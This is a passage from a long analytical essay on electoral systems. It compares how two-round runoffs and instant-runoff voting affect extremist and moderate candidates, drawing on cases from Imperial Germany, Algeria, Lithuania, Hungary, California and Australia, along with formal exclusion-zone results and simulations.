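The party won the most votes in each of these elections but did not become the largest in the Reichstag until 1912. Runoffs explain only part of the gap between its votes and its seats. Constituencies had about 100,000 inhabitants each in 1871, and the government and the parties of the right refused to redraw them as people moved to the cities, where the Social Democrats were strongest. By 1912 one constituency on the edge of Berlin had more than 300,000 registered voters, while the state of Schaumburg-Lippe,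 which also elected one member, had about 10,000.

But the boundaries were the same in 1903, 1907 and 1912, so they cannot explain why the party's seats halved and then more than doubled. In 1907 its share of the vote fell by less than three points, but it lost 38 of its 81 seats. Bertram (1964), in *Die Wahlen zum Deutschen Reichstag vom Jahre 1912*, attributes the losses to the nationalist enthusiasm of the campaign and to pacts among the conservative and liberal parties that supported the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow. Turnout rose from about 76 to about 85 per cent. The Social Democrats reached about 90 runoffs and won 14.

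Bülow's alliance broke up in 1909, and the left-liberals went into opposition. They merged into the Progressive People's Party the next year. Before the 1912 runoffs, the Progressives secretly agreed to support Social Democrats against the right in 31 constituencies. In return, the Social Democrats would support Progressives against the right elsewhere, and would barely campaign in 16 constituencies where the two parties faced each other. This time the Social Democrats won 46 of about 120 runoffs. The Progressives, who had won no seats in the first round, won 41.

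Suppose a Social Democrat gets 42 votes in the first round, a Conservative 32 and a Progressive 26. The Progressive is eliminated, and to win, the Conservative must gain over ten more votes than the Social Democrat does. If 19 Progressive voters back the Conservative, four back the Social Democrat and three stay at home, the Conservative wins by 51 to 46. If the pact persuades 12 to back the Social Democrat, while eight back the Conservative and six stay at home, the Social Democrat wins by 54 to 40.

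The pact does not explain the whole recovery. Of the 67 seats the party gained between 1907 and 1912, 35 were additional outright wins in the first round, which required no help from other parties. The party probably won some of the other 32 because it started runoffs with more votes. But its success rate in runoffs rose from about 16 to about 38 per cent while its vote share rose only six points, and the most obvious reason is the end of the united front against it.

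*Radical Party Entry, Electoral Alliances, and the Introduction of Proportional Representation* (2020) also finds that established parties allied against strong socialist rivals. It examines constituencies from 1890 to 1912 with the cutoff method that Bordignon and colleagues used on Italian towns. Some of the alliances began before the first round, when several parties backed one candidate so that someone other than a Social Democrat would reach the runoff.

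### Algeria's unfinished election

In December 1991 Algeria held its first multiparty parliamentary election since independence in 1962. The National Liberation Front (FLN), the only legal party for most of that time, had written the electoral law and drawn the boundaries in its own favour. As in the German Empire, a candidate who won more than half of the valid votes took the seat outright. In any of the 430 seats where no one did, the top two candidates were due to meet in a runoff three weeks later.

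The main challenger was the Islamic Salvation Front (FIS, from its French initials), which wanted an Islamic state. Ali Belhadj, one of its two best-known leaders, had denounced democracy as un-Islamic, although other members promised to respect elections. Many of its voters were probably protesting against unemployment, corruption and the FLN's long rule. The first round filled 232 seats, including three won by independents.

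| Party | Vote (%) | Seats won outright | Votes per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic Salvation Front | 47.3 | 188 | 17,000 |
| Socialist Forces Front | 7.4 | 25 | 20,000 |
| National Liberation Front | 23.4 | 16 | 101,000 |

The FIS won 81 per cent of the seats decided that day with less than half of the national vote. Its support was spread across the populous north, where it won more than 50 per cent of the vote in many constituencies. The Socialist Forces Front won nearly as many seats per vote because most of its voters lived in one region, Kabylia. The FLN received three times as many votes as the Socialists but seldom won a majority in a constituency.

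The FIS needed only 28 of the remaining 198 seats, or 14 per cent, for a majority in parliament. In France in 2024, the National Rally won 26 per cent of its two-candidate runoffs against unusually united opponents. At that rate, the FIS would have finished with nearly 240 seats even if its opponents had all united against it. It needed 135 of the 198 for the three-quarters majority required to change the constitution, and many observers expected it to win that many.

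On 11 January 1992, five days before the second round, the army forced President Chadli Bendjedid to resign, and the new authorities cancelled the election. They banned the FIS in March. The civil war that followed killed at least 100,000 people by most estimates.

A runoff could not have stopped the FIS in the 188 seats it had already won. It had a majority of the valid votes in each, so its candidates were the Condorcet winners among those who voted. The party's opponents could reply that only a quarter of registered voters nationally had chosen it, since 41 per cent had stayed at home and nearly 12 per cent of the ballots were invalid. It had also lost more than a million votes since the 1990 local elections, when it won 54 per cent.

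The French requirement that an outright winner have the votes of a quarter of the electorate would have made little difference. Valid votes came to 52 per cent of Algeria's registered voters, so a candidate with half the valid votes had the support of 26 per cent of the electorate. Proportional representation would have made more difference. It would have given the FIS about 203 seats, 13 short of a majority, so the party would have needed a partner to govern.

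### Lithuania's front against the conservatives

Lithuania elects 70 members of its parliament, the Seimas, from national party lists and 71 in single-member constituencies with a top-two runoff. In October 2024 a new party, Dawn of Nemunas, came third in the list vote. Its founder, Remigijus Žemaitaitis, had been expelled from his previous party over antisemitic statements. ABC News' *Lithuania votes in the 2nd round of its parliamentary election* reported that many people considered Dawn of Nemunas a pariah.

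A candidate no longer seems to need half of the vote to win outright. OSW (2024), a Polish research centre, says that a candidate needs more than half of the votes, with a minimum turnout. But the scholar Rokas Stabingis writes that the eight first-round winners, who included Žemaitaitis, qualified because more than 20 per cent of registered voters supported them, which fits a 2022 change to the electoral code. At the 2024 turnout, 20 per cent of registered voters was about 40 per cent of the valid votes. This threshold has the weakness that Bouton identified in 40 per cent rules, which is that a candidate can win despite the opposition of most voters, before those voters have a chance to unite.

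The other 63 seats went to runoffs on 27 October. The table combines the official results with the number of finalists from *Lithuania's parliamentary run-offs* (2024), a report by LRT, the country's public broadcaster.

| Party | List vote (%) | Runoffs contested | Runoffs won | Share won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 19.7 | 37 | 32 | 86 |
| Homeland Union (conservative) | 18.4 | 33 | 10 | 30 |
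| Dawn of Nemunas | 15.3 | 13 | 5 | 38 |
| Union of Democrats "For Lithuania" | 9.4 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Farmers and Greens | 7.2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Liberals' Movement | 7.9 | 9 | 4 | 44 |

In Lithuania, Dawn of Nemunas won a larger share of its runoffs than the governing conservatives did. Five days before the vote, several opposition parties had agreed to support one another's candidates wherever they faced a conservative. Perminas (2024), in *Opposition parties agree to back each other against conservatives in Lithuania’s run-offs*, reports that members of parliament from Dawn of Nemunas attended the press conference announcing the agreement. OSW attributes the Social Democrats' victory to voters who mobilised against the conservatives in the second round. The agreement was therefore aimed at an unpopular government, and Dawn of Nemunas, the party with the most extreme reputation, was part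 of it.

Dawn of Nemunas still won only six of the 71 constituency seats, about 8 per cent, compared with 14 of the 70 list seats. Most of this gap arose before the second round. Its local candidates took 10.8 per cent of the constituency vote, four and a half points less than its list, perhaps because few people had heard of them. A proportional share of the constituency seats would have been about eight, so the two rounds together reduced the party's total by only about two. All six of its constituencies were in the west of the country, where its support was concentrated.

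A runoff even let a smaller nationalist party into parliament. The National Alliance won 2.9 per cent of the list vote, below the 5 per cent needed for list seats, but its only candidate to reach a runoff, Vytautas Sinica, won a constituency in Vilnius. It is impossible to tell from a single contest whether voters chose Sinica because they liked him or because they disliked his opponent more.

After the election, party leaders mattered more than the voting rule. Šuliokas (2024), in *Lithuania's parliament elections*, expected Dawn of Nemunas to stay in opposition because the Social Democrats, who had 52 of the 141 seats, could form a 78-seat majority with the Union of Democrats and the Liberals. The Social Democrats had also ruled out governing with Dawn of Nemunas, but in November they formed a coalition with it and the Union of Democrats.

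### Hungary's radical right and the largest party

From 1990 to 2010, Hungary elected 176 of its 386 members of parliament in single-member constituencies and the rest from regional and national lists. The constituency rule resembled the French one. If nobody won outright, the top three candidates and anyone else with at least 15 per cent could go on to the second round, where the candidate with the most votes won. If first-round turnout was below half, all the candidates could stand again.

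No radical-right party won a constituency in any of the six elections under this system, so all the seats these parties won came from lists. In 1998 the Justice and Life Party, led by the antisemitic writer István Csurka, won 5.5 per cent of the list vote and 14 seats. In 2010 Jobbik, which was then hostile to Roma and linked to a banned uniformed movement, won 16.7 per cent of the list vote and 47 seats.

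The runoff explains little of this result, although it resembles the National Front's record in France before 2017. The Justice and Life Party had less than 6 per cent of the vote, spread across the country, and was unlikely to win a constituency under any rule. Jobbik was three times as large, but the conservative Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, had 53 per cent of the constituency vote and won 119 seats outright. Jobbik would probably have won few or no constituencies in a single round.

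A better test came after Hungary dropped the second round. In a 2015 by-election in Tapolca, Jobbik won its first constituency with 35.3 per cent of the vote, ahead of Fidesz with 34.4 and the left with 26.3. A runoff might have stopped it, but only if enough left-wing voters had been willing to elect a Fidesz candidate, and many of them may have preferred Jobbik.

Second rounds in Hungary did more to decide which large party governed than to keep extremists out. In 1998 the Socialists led Fidesz by 29.8 to 21.4 per cent in the first-round constituency vote. Between the rounds, Fidesz and the Smallholders, a populist farmers' party, withdrew candidates in each other's favour. Fidesz and its allied candidates then won 89 second-round contests to the Socialists' 54. Being able to make agreements helped the Smallholders, as it had helped the French Communists in the 1960s. The Smallholders won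 12 constituencies and joined the government.

In 2010 the second round helped the largest party further. Fidesz won 54 of the 57 remaining contests, including one with a joint candidate, giving it 173 of the 176 constituencies and 263 seats in total. That was just above the two-thirds needed to change the constitution, although a proportional share for its 53 per cent of the list vote would have been about 204 seats. Fidesz used this majority to adopt a new constitution and to replace the two-round system with a single round. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, later stopped classing Hungary as a democracy. Few commentators called Fidesz extremist in 2010, so the runoff did not fail at its supposed task of keeping extremists out, but the result shows how much power single-member seats can give a party with a little over half of the vote.

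### Top-two primaries in California and Washington

Most American states choose congressional candidates in party primaries before the November general election. In a closed primary, only a party's registered members vote. If the district is safe for that party, its members in effect choose the winner, whose views may be far from those of the district's median voter.

Washington since 2008 and California since 2012 have put candidates from all parties on one primary ballot and sent the top two to the general election, even if both belong to the same party. Nobody can win in the first round, so the reform adds little to the protection that two-party contests already provide against a minority winner in November. Its supporters hope it will change which two candidates reach the general election.

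In a top-two primary, a moderate's chances can depend on how the other party's vote divides. Suppose a constituency has 60 Democratic voters and 40 Republican ones. Among the Democrats, 35 prefer a left-wing candidate and 25 a moderate. In a closed primary the left-winger wins, then beats the Republican in November by 60 to 40. In a top-two primary with two Republicans who get 22 and 18 votes, the finalists are the two Democrats, and the moderate wins by 65 to 35 if all the Republicans vote for the moderate. Even if half of them stay at home, the moderate wins by 45 to 35. But if only one Republican stands and gets all 40 Republican votes, the moderate comes third and the left-winger wins as before.

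In *Reducing Legislative Polarization* (2020), the political scientist Grose compared legislators elected under different rules between 2003 and 2018. Grose relied on ballot measures and court rulings that had introduced or ended top-two primaries, because politicians were less likely to have designed those changes to suit themselves. Both new and sitting legislators elected through top-two primaries were less extreme than those from closed primaries. Open primaries, in which voters need not be registered with the party, also seemed to reduce extremity, but Grose is quoted in a USC summary as saying that the effect of top-two primaries was almost twice as large as that of open primaries.

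McGhee and Shor (2017), in *Has The Top Two Primary Elected More Moderates*, also studied the reform's effects in the two states and found them inconsistent. The evidence of moderation was stronger in California than in Washington, but California had changed other rules at about the same time. An independent commission had redrawn its constituencies, and voters had altered the term limits for state legislators. McGhee and Shor thought these changes might explain some of the apparent effect.

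There are several reasons why the two studies differ:

- Grose studied members of Congress, while McGhee and Shor worked largely with state legislators, whose term limits had changed.
- Grose had more years of elections after the reform.
- Grose's main comparison is with closed primaries. Since open primaries had about half the effect of top-two primaries, a state that already had open ones should have less to gain.

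The comparison with closed primaries may also explain part of the difference between California and Washington. Before its reform, Washington let voters choose which party's primary to vote in, while most primary voters in California could vote only for their own party's candidates. The new commission remains a problem for any estimate from California, including Grose's, because it also drew the state's congressional districts.

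Voters may also be unable to tell which candidates are moderate. Before California's first regular top-two primary, in 2012, Ahler, Citrin and Lenz ran an experiment, randomly giving voters either the new ballot or an old-style party ballot. Moderate candidates did no better on the new ballot, apparently because most voters knew too little about the candidates' positions. They note that one earlier study found that a 1998 reform in California helped moderates, while several others found that open primaries had no effect.

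The final may be easier for voters than the primary because they have only two candidates to learn about. Unite America's *New report shows that top two nonpartisan primaries are improving california politics* cites research by Jesse Crosson, who found that winners of general elections between two members of one party were significantly more moderate than those who beat an opponent from the other party. Part of this difference could reflect the kinds of constituencies that produce same-party contests. These contests are also a minority, accounting for eight of California's 53 House races in 2012. Unite America, which campaigns for nonpartisan primaries, also says that a report extending Grose's data reached the same conclusion as Grose.

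In one of those eight, the system failed by its own standards. Four Democrats split their party's primary vote in the 31st district, which leaned Democratic. Two Republicans, Gary Miller and Bob Dutton, reached the general election with 27 and 25 per cent, and Miller won the seat even though Barack Obama carried the district easily on the same day. In 2014 the Democrat Pete Aguilar, who had narrowly missed the general election two years earlier, reached it and won.

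These studies measure how far legislators' records are from the centre, usually on a scale based on their votes. The average can move towards the centre even if no candidate whom most people would call an extremist loses. The American evidence is therefore about moderation in general, while the European and Algerian cases concern parties that their opponents wanted to keep out altogether.

### What separates success from failure

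The effect a runoff can have depends first on how large a majority opposes a party in each constituency. A party with 5 or 10 per cent everywhere wins no seats under plurality voting either, so its defeat is little evidence of the second round's effect. A party with more than half of the vote in a constituency wins with or without a runoff. The second round matters for parties between these levels, especially those that would lead a divided field with 25 to 45 per cent. The German Social Democrats were in this range in many constituencies, as the French Communists and the National Rally have been. The FIS was above this range in almost half of Algeria's constituencies.

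National vote shares can hide whether a party's opponents had a majority in each constituency and whether they needed to unite against it. The Social Democrats in 1912 and the FIS in 1991 both won less than half of the national vote, but the FIS won outright in 44 per cent of constituencies and the Social Democrats in 16 per cent. The 84 per cent who voted against Jobbik nationally included a Fidesz majority that didn't need an alliance to defeat it.

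Within the range where runoffs matter, they keep a party out only if the other parties can combine against it. The same party, under the same rules and boundaries, won about one runoff in six in 1907 and three in eight in 1912, after one group of its opponents had changed sides. In Lithuania, the opponents of Dawn of Nemunas were trying to defeat a different party. The parties' leaders could not order voters to follow them, but they used their agreements to show voters which finalist their own side preferred.

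If the threshold for outright victory is below half, as in Lithuania, a candidate can win while a majority is still divided. Even with a threshold of half, an outright win removes the chance for different people to vote in a second round. In an average Algerian constituency with 100 registered voters, 52 cast valid votes, so 27 were enough to win, and the other 48 people had abstained or spoiled their ballots. Under the rule used in California and Washington, every constituency would have voted again, and the FIS's opponents would have had three weeks to find two or three more votes per 100 registered voters than the FIS could. In Romania in 2025, a surge of new voters defeated the first-round leader. Nobody knows whether Algeria's abstainers would have done the same, since many had stayed away because they trusted neither the FIS nor the FLN.

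## Does instant-runoff voting protect moderates better in theory?

Voters in a runoff can choose only between the candidates who advance from the first round. Instant-runoff voting selects its finalists differently, and many of its supporters argue that this gives moderates a better chance against extremists.

### Removing one candidate at a time

With three candidates, two-round and instant-runoff voting elect the same person if the same people vote and rank the candidates honestly, because both begin by removing the candidate with the fewest first choices. Instant-runoff voting therefore cannot prevent a centre squeeze among three candidates.

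With four or more candidates, the results can differ. In the earlier example with 100 voters, a top-two runoff put E against L and elected L. Instant-runoff voting gives this count:

| Stage | L | C | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 28 | 25 | 17 | 30 |
| After R drops out | 28 | 42 | – | 30 |
| After L drops out | – | 70 | – | 30 |

All 17 of R's supporters rank C second, so their votes transfer to C and lift C from third place to first. C, the Condorcet winner, then beats E by 70 to 30. Such transfers might have helped Lionel Jospin in France in 2002, when eight candidates divided the left's vote.

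How a system eliminates candidates does not depend on the number of polling days. Grofman (2008), in *A taxonomy of runoff methods*, showed that every runoff in which voters mark one name has a ranked-ballot counterpart that gives the same result if voters are sincere. The counterpart of the top-two runoff is the contingent vote, which Queensland, Australia, used from 1892 to 1942. Officials keep the two candidates with the most first choices and give every other ballot to whichever of them the voter ranked higher. Instant-runoff voting is the counterpart of a series of votes in which the last-placed candidate drops out after each one.

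### A protected middle range

Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) proved in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* that removing candidates one at a time can make it impossible for extremists to win. They assume that voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and rank candidates by distance. If at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the instant-runoff winner always comes from that range. They call such a range an exclusion zone.

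The proof uses the fact that when voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a candidate with rivals on both sides gets a vote share equal to half the distance between the nearest rival on each side. A candidate between rivals at 0.2 and 0.8, for example, gets 30 per cent of the vote. In what follows, candidates inside the range are moderates and the others are extremists.

1. Candidates drop out one at a time, so unless only moderates remain, a point comes when one moderate, M, faces one or more extremists.
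2. If extremists remain on both sides of M, the nearest ones are below 1/6 and above 5/6. They are more than two-thirds of the line apart, so M has more than a third of the vote.
3. When three or more candidates remain, the one in last place has at most a third. M therefore cannot be the next to drop out.
4. Eventually extremists remain on one side only. The point halfway between M and the nearest of them lies beyond the centre of the line, so M has more than half of the vote and wins.

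No narrower range centred on the middle of the line has this property. With candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the shares are 35, 30 and 35 per cent, so the centrist drops out and one of the others wins. If nobody stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the candidate closest to the centre wins.

Plurality voting has no such protected range. If candidates stand at 0.15, 0.8 and 0.9, they get 47.5, 37.5 and 15 per cent of the vote, and the extremist at 0.15 wins. Under instant-runoff voting, the candidate at 0.9 is eliminated and the one at 0.8 wins by 52.5 to 47.5 per cent. If three candidates take random positions, the formulas that Tomlinson and colleagues derived imply that an extremist wins about 11 per cent of the time under plurality voting and 4 per cent under instant-runoff voting. With five candidates, the instant-runoff figure falls to 0.4 per cent.

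However, the protected range covers two-thirds of the voters. Suppose the third of voters furthest to the right support a far-right party, roughly the National Rally's share in 2024, and its candidate stands in the middle of those supporters. That candidate is at 5/6, the edge of the range, so the theorem does not rule out a win.

### Why a top-two runoff has no such range

The proof fails for a top-two runoff because the first round can eliminate all the moderates at once. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2025) lists as an open question whether top-two runoffs have exclusion zones on a line. For evenly spread voters, a short calculation gives the answer.

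Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and prefer candidates closer to them. Fifteen candidates stand, one at 0.1, thirteen moderates spaced 0.05 apart from 0.2 to 0.8, and one at 0.91. The moderates share 70.5 per cent of the vote, but none gets more than 8 per cent. In a two-round election, the candidates at 0.1 and 0.91 reach the runoff with 15 and 14.5 per cent, and the candidate at 0.1 wins it by 50.5 to 49.5. Any of the moderates would have beaten either finalist one against one, and instant-runoff voting would have elected one of them.

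The same failure can happen with only four candidates. In the table, two moderates have similar positions near the centre. Figures are percentages of voters.

| Position | First choices | After 0.45 drops out | After 0.91 drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.45 | 22.5 | – | – |
| 0.55 | 23.0 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| 0.91 | 27.0 | 27.0 | – |

A top-two runoff again elects the candidate at 0.1, while instant-runoff voting elects the one at 0.55. The extremists could stand much closer to the two ends and still reach the final if the moderates were close enough together. So when voters are evenly spread, a top-two runoff doesn't protect any middle range.

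This failure requires two extremist finalists. A moderate who reaches the final is closer to the median voter than an extremist opponent, and so wins. The finals in Peru in 2021 and Chile in 2025 had two candidates far from the centre, as would a French final between Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon. In the French presidential runoffs of 2002, 2017 and 2022, the far-right finalist faced Jacques Chirac or Emmanuel Macron, so this weakness did not matter.

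### When a top-two runoff does better

If voters prefer candidates closer to them, the winner of a top-two runoff is never further from the median voter than the candidate who led the first round. The leader is always in the final and can lose it only to someone closer to the median voter.

Grofman and Feld (2004) proved in *If you like the alternative vote* that with up to four candidates and single-peaked preferences, instant-runoff voting is at least as likely as plurality voting to elect the Condorcet winner. This can fail with five or more candidates. In their counterexample, voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the candidates stand at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91. Plurality voting elects the Condorcet winner, at 50, but instant-runoff voting eliminates that candidate.

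| Position | First choices (%) | After 9 and 91 drop out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19 | – |
| 29 | 20.5 | 39.5 |
| 50 | 21 | 21 |
| 71 | 20.5 | 39.5 |
| 91 | 19 | – |

The centrist leads the first count and would beat any other candidate head to head, but gains no transferred votes and is eliminated next. In a top-two runoff, the centrist would have reached the final and beaten either opponent by 60.5 to 39.5. The middle-range theorem still holds, because 29 and 71 are both inside that range. It limits how extreme the winner can be but does not ensure that the most moderate candidate wins.

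Instant-runoff voting thus helps moderates most when several of them split the centrist vote, as in the fifteen-candidate example. A top-two runoff helps more when a single centrist is in the top two on first choices but transfers would put rivals on both sides ahead.

Both examples rest on the premise that the Condorcet winner should win, which some reformers dispute. Grofman and Feld report an objection from Robert Richie, a leading American campaigner for instant-runoff voting, that a Condorcet winner may be a "wishy-washy" candidate with little first-choice support. That is a reasonable worry about a centrist with 10 per cent of first choices, but it does not apply to Grofman and Feld's five-candidate example, where the centrist had the most first choices.

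### Polarised voters and a second dimension

The width of the protected range depends on how voters are distributed. Tomlinson and colleagues extended their theorem to other symmetrical electorates. If voters bunch in the middle, the range runs from the position with a sixth of the voters to its left to the position with a sixth to its right. If voters thin out towards the middle, the range widens and excludes fewer candidates.

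If more than a third of the voters are in the outermost quarter of the line at each end, the effect reverses. Suppose 40 per cent are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, another 40 per cent between 0.8 and 1, and 20 per cent in between. As long as one candidate stands in the left-hand third and one in the right-hand third, nobody in the middle third can win. The last candidate left on each side has more than a third of the vote, so neither can be eliminated before the centrists. With candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the shares are 45, 10 and 45. A top-two runoff would also eliminate the centrist here, but it could elect the centrist if enough candidates divided the vote at each end.

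The theorem also depends on politics having a single dimension. In their 2025 paper, Tomlinson and colleagues consider voters who differ on two or more issues, such as taxes and immigration, and are spread evenly over a rectangle or a box with more dimensions. They prove that instant-runoff voting then has no exclusion zone short of the whole space. The argument goes step by step from the centre to a corner:

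1. The centre beats every other position one against one, so any exclusion zone has to include it.
2. There is a set of candidates in which the one at the centre loses and somebody else can win. The zone has to include that winner's position too.
3. Further sets of candidates repeat this step, and each winner can lose in the next set, until the winner stands at a corner.
4. A candidate at a corner can lose to any rival one against one. A zone that includes a corner therefore has to include every other position as well.

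This proves that no region around the centre is certain to exclude candidates from outside it, but it does not prove that such candidates often win. The step-by-step argument also relies on the regular shape of the box. Tomlinson and colleagues found an irregular two-dimensional electorate that does have an exclusion zone. About 60 per cent of the voters are in one large group, and no candidate at the far end of the smaller group can win if another stands anywhere else. They also modelled elections in 56 American middle schools, with pupils voting for whoever was closest to them in the friendship network. Thirty-three schools probably had a zone, but it covered 95 per cent of pupils on average and so excluded very few.

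### What simulations find

Simulations can estimate how often the outcomes that theorems show to be possible occur. *Why Party Leaders Are More Extreme than Their Members* (McGann, Grofman and Koetzle, 2002) studies how parties in the US House of Representatives choose their leaders. They hold a series of votes and remove the last-placed candidate after each one, which is the same as instant-runoff voting if voters are sincere. The paper simulates 1,000 elections for each of several assumptions about who stands, with ten candidates per election and voters placed according to the records of real members of Congress.

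The Condorcet winner won between 27 and 59 per cent of the time, depending on the party and the candidates. Winners tended to come from the part of the party where members were most concentrated. On a scale where 100 is the most liberal, the median Democrat was at 70 and the typical winner at 75 to 77. The effect was smaller among Republicans. With ten candidates, several may be close to the median, so electing someone other than the Condorcet winner is often a small error.

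Few simulations compare the two runoff systems directly. Mukherjee (2026) did so in *Electoral Systems Simulator*, using voters with positions on two issues. In the most polarised case, there were five candidates, and the voters formed two clusters of 55 and 45 per cent. The two-round system, instant-runoff voting and plurality voting all elected the same candidate, who came from the larger cluster. On a square map with sides of length 1, this candidate was 0.23 from the voters' geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The best of the standard systems produced a result 0.03 from that point. Because this case covers only one arrangement of candidates, it shows that the two runoff systems can fail together but not how often they do.

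Atkinson, Foley and Ganz compared instant-runoff voting with Condorcet methods, which use ranked ballots to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. They simulated American elections with voters placed according to a large national survey, and found that Condorcet methods elected much more moderate candidates than instant-runoff voting did, especially in polarised states. They assumed that everybody votes, knows where each candidate stands and ranks all of them.

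McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, repeated the exercise and then relaxed those assumptions. With complete rankings and four candidates, the instant-runoff winner was on average 41 per cent further from the median voter than the Condorcet winner in Michigan, and 14 per cent further in Vermont. In further simulations, about a third of voters ranked only one candidate, as in real American elections. When voters left out the candidates furthest from them, the gap nearly disappeared in most states. When they left candidates out at random, it shrank less. McCune and colleagues do not know which pattern is closer to reality.

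The gap closed largely because Condorcet methods got worse. A centrist needs second-choice rankings from voters on the left and right to win one-on-one comparisons, and incomplete ballots lack those rankings. When McCune and colleagues combined incomplete ballots with abstention and uncertainty about candidates' positions, the average distance between the Condorcet winner and the median voter almost doubled in some states.

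### One ballot or a pause between two

A ballot that ranks only one candidate stops counting in an instant-runoff election once that candidate is eliminated. This can undo the protection for moderates, because the theorem assumes complete rankings. In the four-candidate example, the candidate at 0.55 needs transfers from supporters of the candidate at 0.45. If more than about 77 per cent of those supporters rank nobody else, the candidate at 0.55 is eliminated too and an extremist wins. In American ranked elections with three or four serious candidates, typically about 35 per cent of voters rank only one, which would be too few to make an extremist win in this example. The 77 per cent threshold would be lower if the two extremists had more first choices.

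Runoffs also lose votes between rounds, as the French presidential elections of 2017 and 2022 showed. Those losses are not directly comparable with the American figure, because a ballot with a single choice still counts if that candidate reaches the final count. FairVote, which campaigns for instant-runoff voting, adds that a second round means a second campaign to pay for, and argues that a single ballot may be better for candidates from racial minorities, partly because of cost and turnout.

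Grofman points out that instant-runoff voters, who rank candidates in advance, know less about one another's preferences than voters who have seen the results of an earlier round. They have to decide whether to rank a disliked moderate above an extremist without knowing whether that choice will matter. Some may leave both off the ballot, even though they would have voted for the moderate in a runoff.

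The pause between rounds also lets people who skipped the first round vote in the second. In Romania in 2025, such voters helped Nicușor Dan overtake George Simion. Under instant-runoff voting, they would have had to vote before knowing how close Simion was to winning. In other elections, such as the French presidential election of 2017, turnout fell in the second round.

In a two-round election, parties can use the time between rounds to make agreements based on the first-round results. Under instant-runoff voting, they can still advise supporters on second choices, but they have to do so before anyone knows who will be left. But they have less need for pacts like those in France in 2024, because a third candidate can't split the vote in the final count. Agreements between rounds also do not always work against extremists. In Lithuania, Dawn of Nemunas benefited from one.

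A country could also combine the two methods. Voters would rank the candidates in the first round, officials would eliminate candidates one at a time until two were left, and those two would face each other in a second vote. In the four-candidate example, the finalists would be the candidates at 0.1 and 0.55 instead of the two extremists, and voters would still have time between rounds to reconsider.

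## What has instant-runoff voting done to extremists in real elections?

Australia has elected its House of Representatives by instant-runoff voting since 1919, the longest record for a national legislature. Voting is compulsory, and voters in federal elections must number every candidate for the ballot to count, so they can't rank just one and drop out of the later counts, as many Americans do.

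### One Nation and the seat of Blair

Pauline Hanson founded One Nation in 1997 to oppose immigration and multiculturalism, and most of the press calls it far right. The table gives its first-preference vote in every House election since then.

| Year | First preferences (%) | Seats won | Seats in proportion to votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 8.4 | 0 | 12 |
| 2001 | 4.3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2004 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
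| 2007 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 1.3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 3.1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 5.0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2025 | 6.4 | 0 | 10 |

Most of these zeros are weak evidence about instant-runoff voting, since the party was too small to win seats under plurality voting either. The revealing case is the Queensland seat of Blair in 1998, where Hanson herself stood and led the first count with 36 per cent. Labor's candidate had 25 per cent, the Liberal Cameron Thompson 22 and the National 10. When the National was eliminated, enough of those votes went to Thompson to put him ahead of Labor. Labor's votes then went mostly to Thompson, who beat Hanson by 53.4 to 46.6. Brent (2026), in *Farrer's national implications?*, attributes this mainly to Labor's how-to-vote cards, leaflets suggesting how a party's supporters should number the candidates.

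Thompson had come third on first preferences, so a top-two runoff would have put Hanson against Labor instead. She might well have won, since she would have needed about 36 per cent of the remaining votes, most of which came from Liberal and National supporters.

Australian how-to-vote cards serve much the same purpose as the withdrawals in France in 2024, since in both countries a party tells its supporters which rival to prefer. Voters can ignore the advice.

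The effect of this advice depends on which party it favours. At Queensland's state election in June 1998, the Liberals and Nationals advised voters to rank One Nation above Labor. One Nation won 22.7 per cent of the vote and 11 of the 89 seats. After a public backlash, the main parties recommended ranking it last almost everywhere in the federal election four months later, when Hanson lost Blair.

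That agreement has broken down. In 2025 the Liberals recommended One Nation as second choice in dozens of federal seats. By May 2026, according to Brent, the Coalition of Liberals and Nationals was ranking One Nation above Labor, the Greens and independents funded by Climate 200, which backs candidates who want stronger climate policy. Labor still puts One Nation last.

### The surge of 2026

One Nation's support grew quickly after the 2025 election. Brent put its average in national polls at about 25 per cent in May 2026. The party also gained a House seat when Barnaby Joyce, a former Nationals leader, joined it.

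| Election in 2026 | One Nation's first preferences (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, March | 22.9 | 4 of 47 seats |
| Farrer federal by-election, May | 39.5 | Won |
| Secret Harbour state by-election, August | about 39 | Won |
| Victoria, November | 20 | 1 of 88 seats by 6 December |

One Nation won its first federal lower-house election in the 2026 by-election for Farrer, a rural seat in New South Wales, according to the Shepparton News. The Australian Electoral Commission's *2026 Farrer By-election* (2026) lists David Farley of One Nation with 39.5 per cent of first preferences, ahead of the independent Michelle Milthorpe with 28.1, the Liberal Raissa Butkowski with 12.4 and the National candidate with 9.8. Labor did not stand. Farley beat Milthorpe in the final count by 57.6 per cent to 42.4.

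The Liberals and Nationals had recommended Farley over Milthorpe, a centrist according to The Point's *Cost-of-living pressures, declining trust driving public anger*. The Tally Room's *New insights from final preference data in Farrer*, an analysis on an Australian elections blog, reports that 59 per cent of Liberal voters and 69 per cent of National voters preferred Farley. Milthorpe therefore received about 37 per cent of the two parties' votes and would have needed about 71 per cent to win. Brent doubts that different how-to-vote cards could have moved so many people.

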